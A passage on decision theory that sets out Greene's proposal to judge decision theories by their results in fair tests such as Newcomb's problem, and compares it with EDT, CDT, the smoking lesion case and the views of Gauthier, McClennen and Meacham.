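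Greene favours testing theories, because he finds it odd for rationality to be a handicap among people who don't differ in ability, belief or luck. He argues that the predictor rewards people only for being predicted to one-box, not for being irrational. A demon who killed everyone who followed CDT, whatever they chose, would not provide a fair test.

Greene's approach does not vindicate EDT, because the same test favours one-boxing even when the agent can see what is in both boxes, where EDT favours two-boxing. It also differs from a common reading of EDT in the *smoking lesion* problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Greene recommends smoking, because following a theory that rules it out prevents no lesions and only deprives people of a pleasure.

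Greene considers several earlier theories of this kind and finds problems with each. David Gauthier proposed following whatever plan would have been best at an earlier time, but did not say which time. Edward McClennen's agents carry out resolutions they have made, which doesn't help an agent who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence. If such an agent reasons causally, her choice depends on the probability she would have assigned at that point to the prediction not having been made yet. If it were below about 0.001, she would take both boxes. Greene doubts that she could assign such a probability at all.

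A causal theorist can accept the results of both experiments and still say that only the experiment on acts is relevant to what to do now. The theory that was best to adopt may recommend an act whose only effect now is to lose a thousand dollars. Greene replies that decision theories are the right thing to test, but that is the point in dispute. His test also gives no support to one-boxing if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because no theory she adopts can then affect the forecast, yet an evidentialist would still take one box. Greene thinks an experiment on that case would test whatever produced the agent.

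Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. Learners have the same difficulty with the two unforgiving predictors, which punish opposite acts. Each predictor responds only to what the learner does, so both seem fair by Greene's standard, but no learner can be sure of doing well against both. Ranking learners by success therefore requires some view about which predictors they are likely to face.
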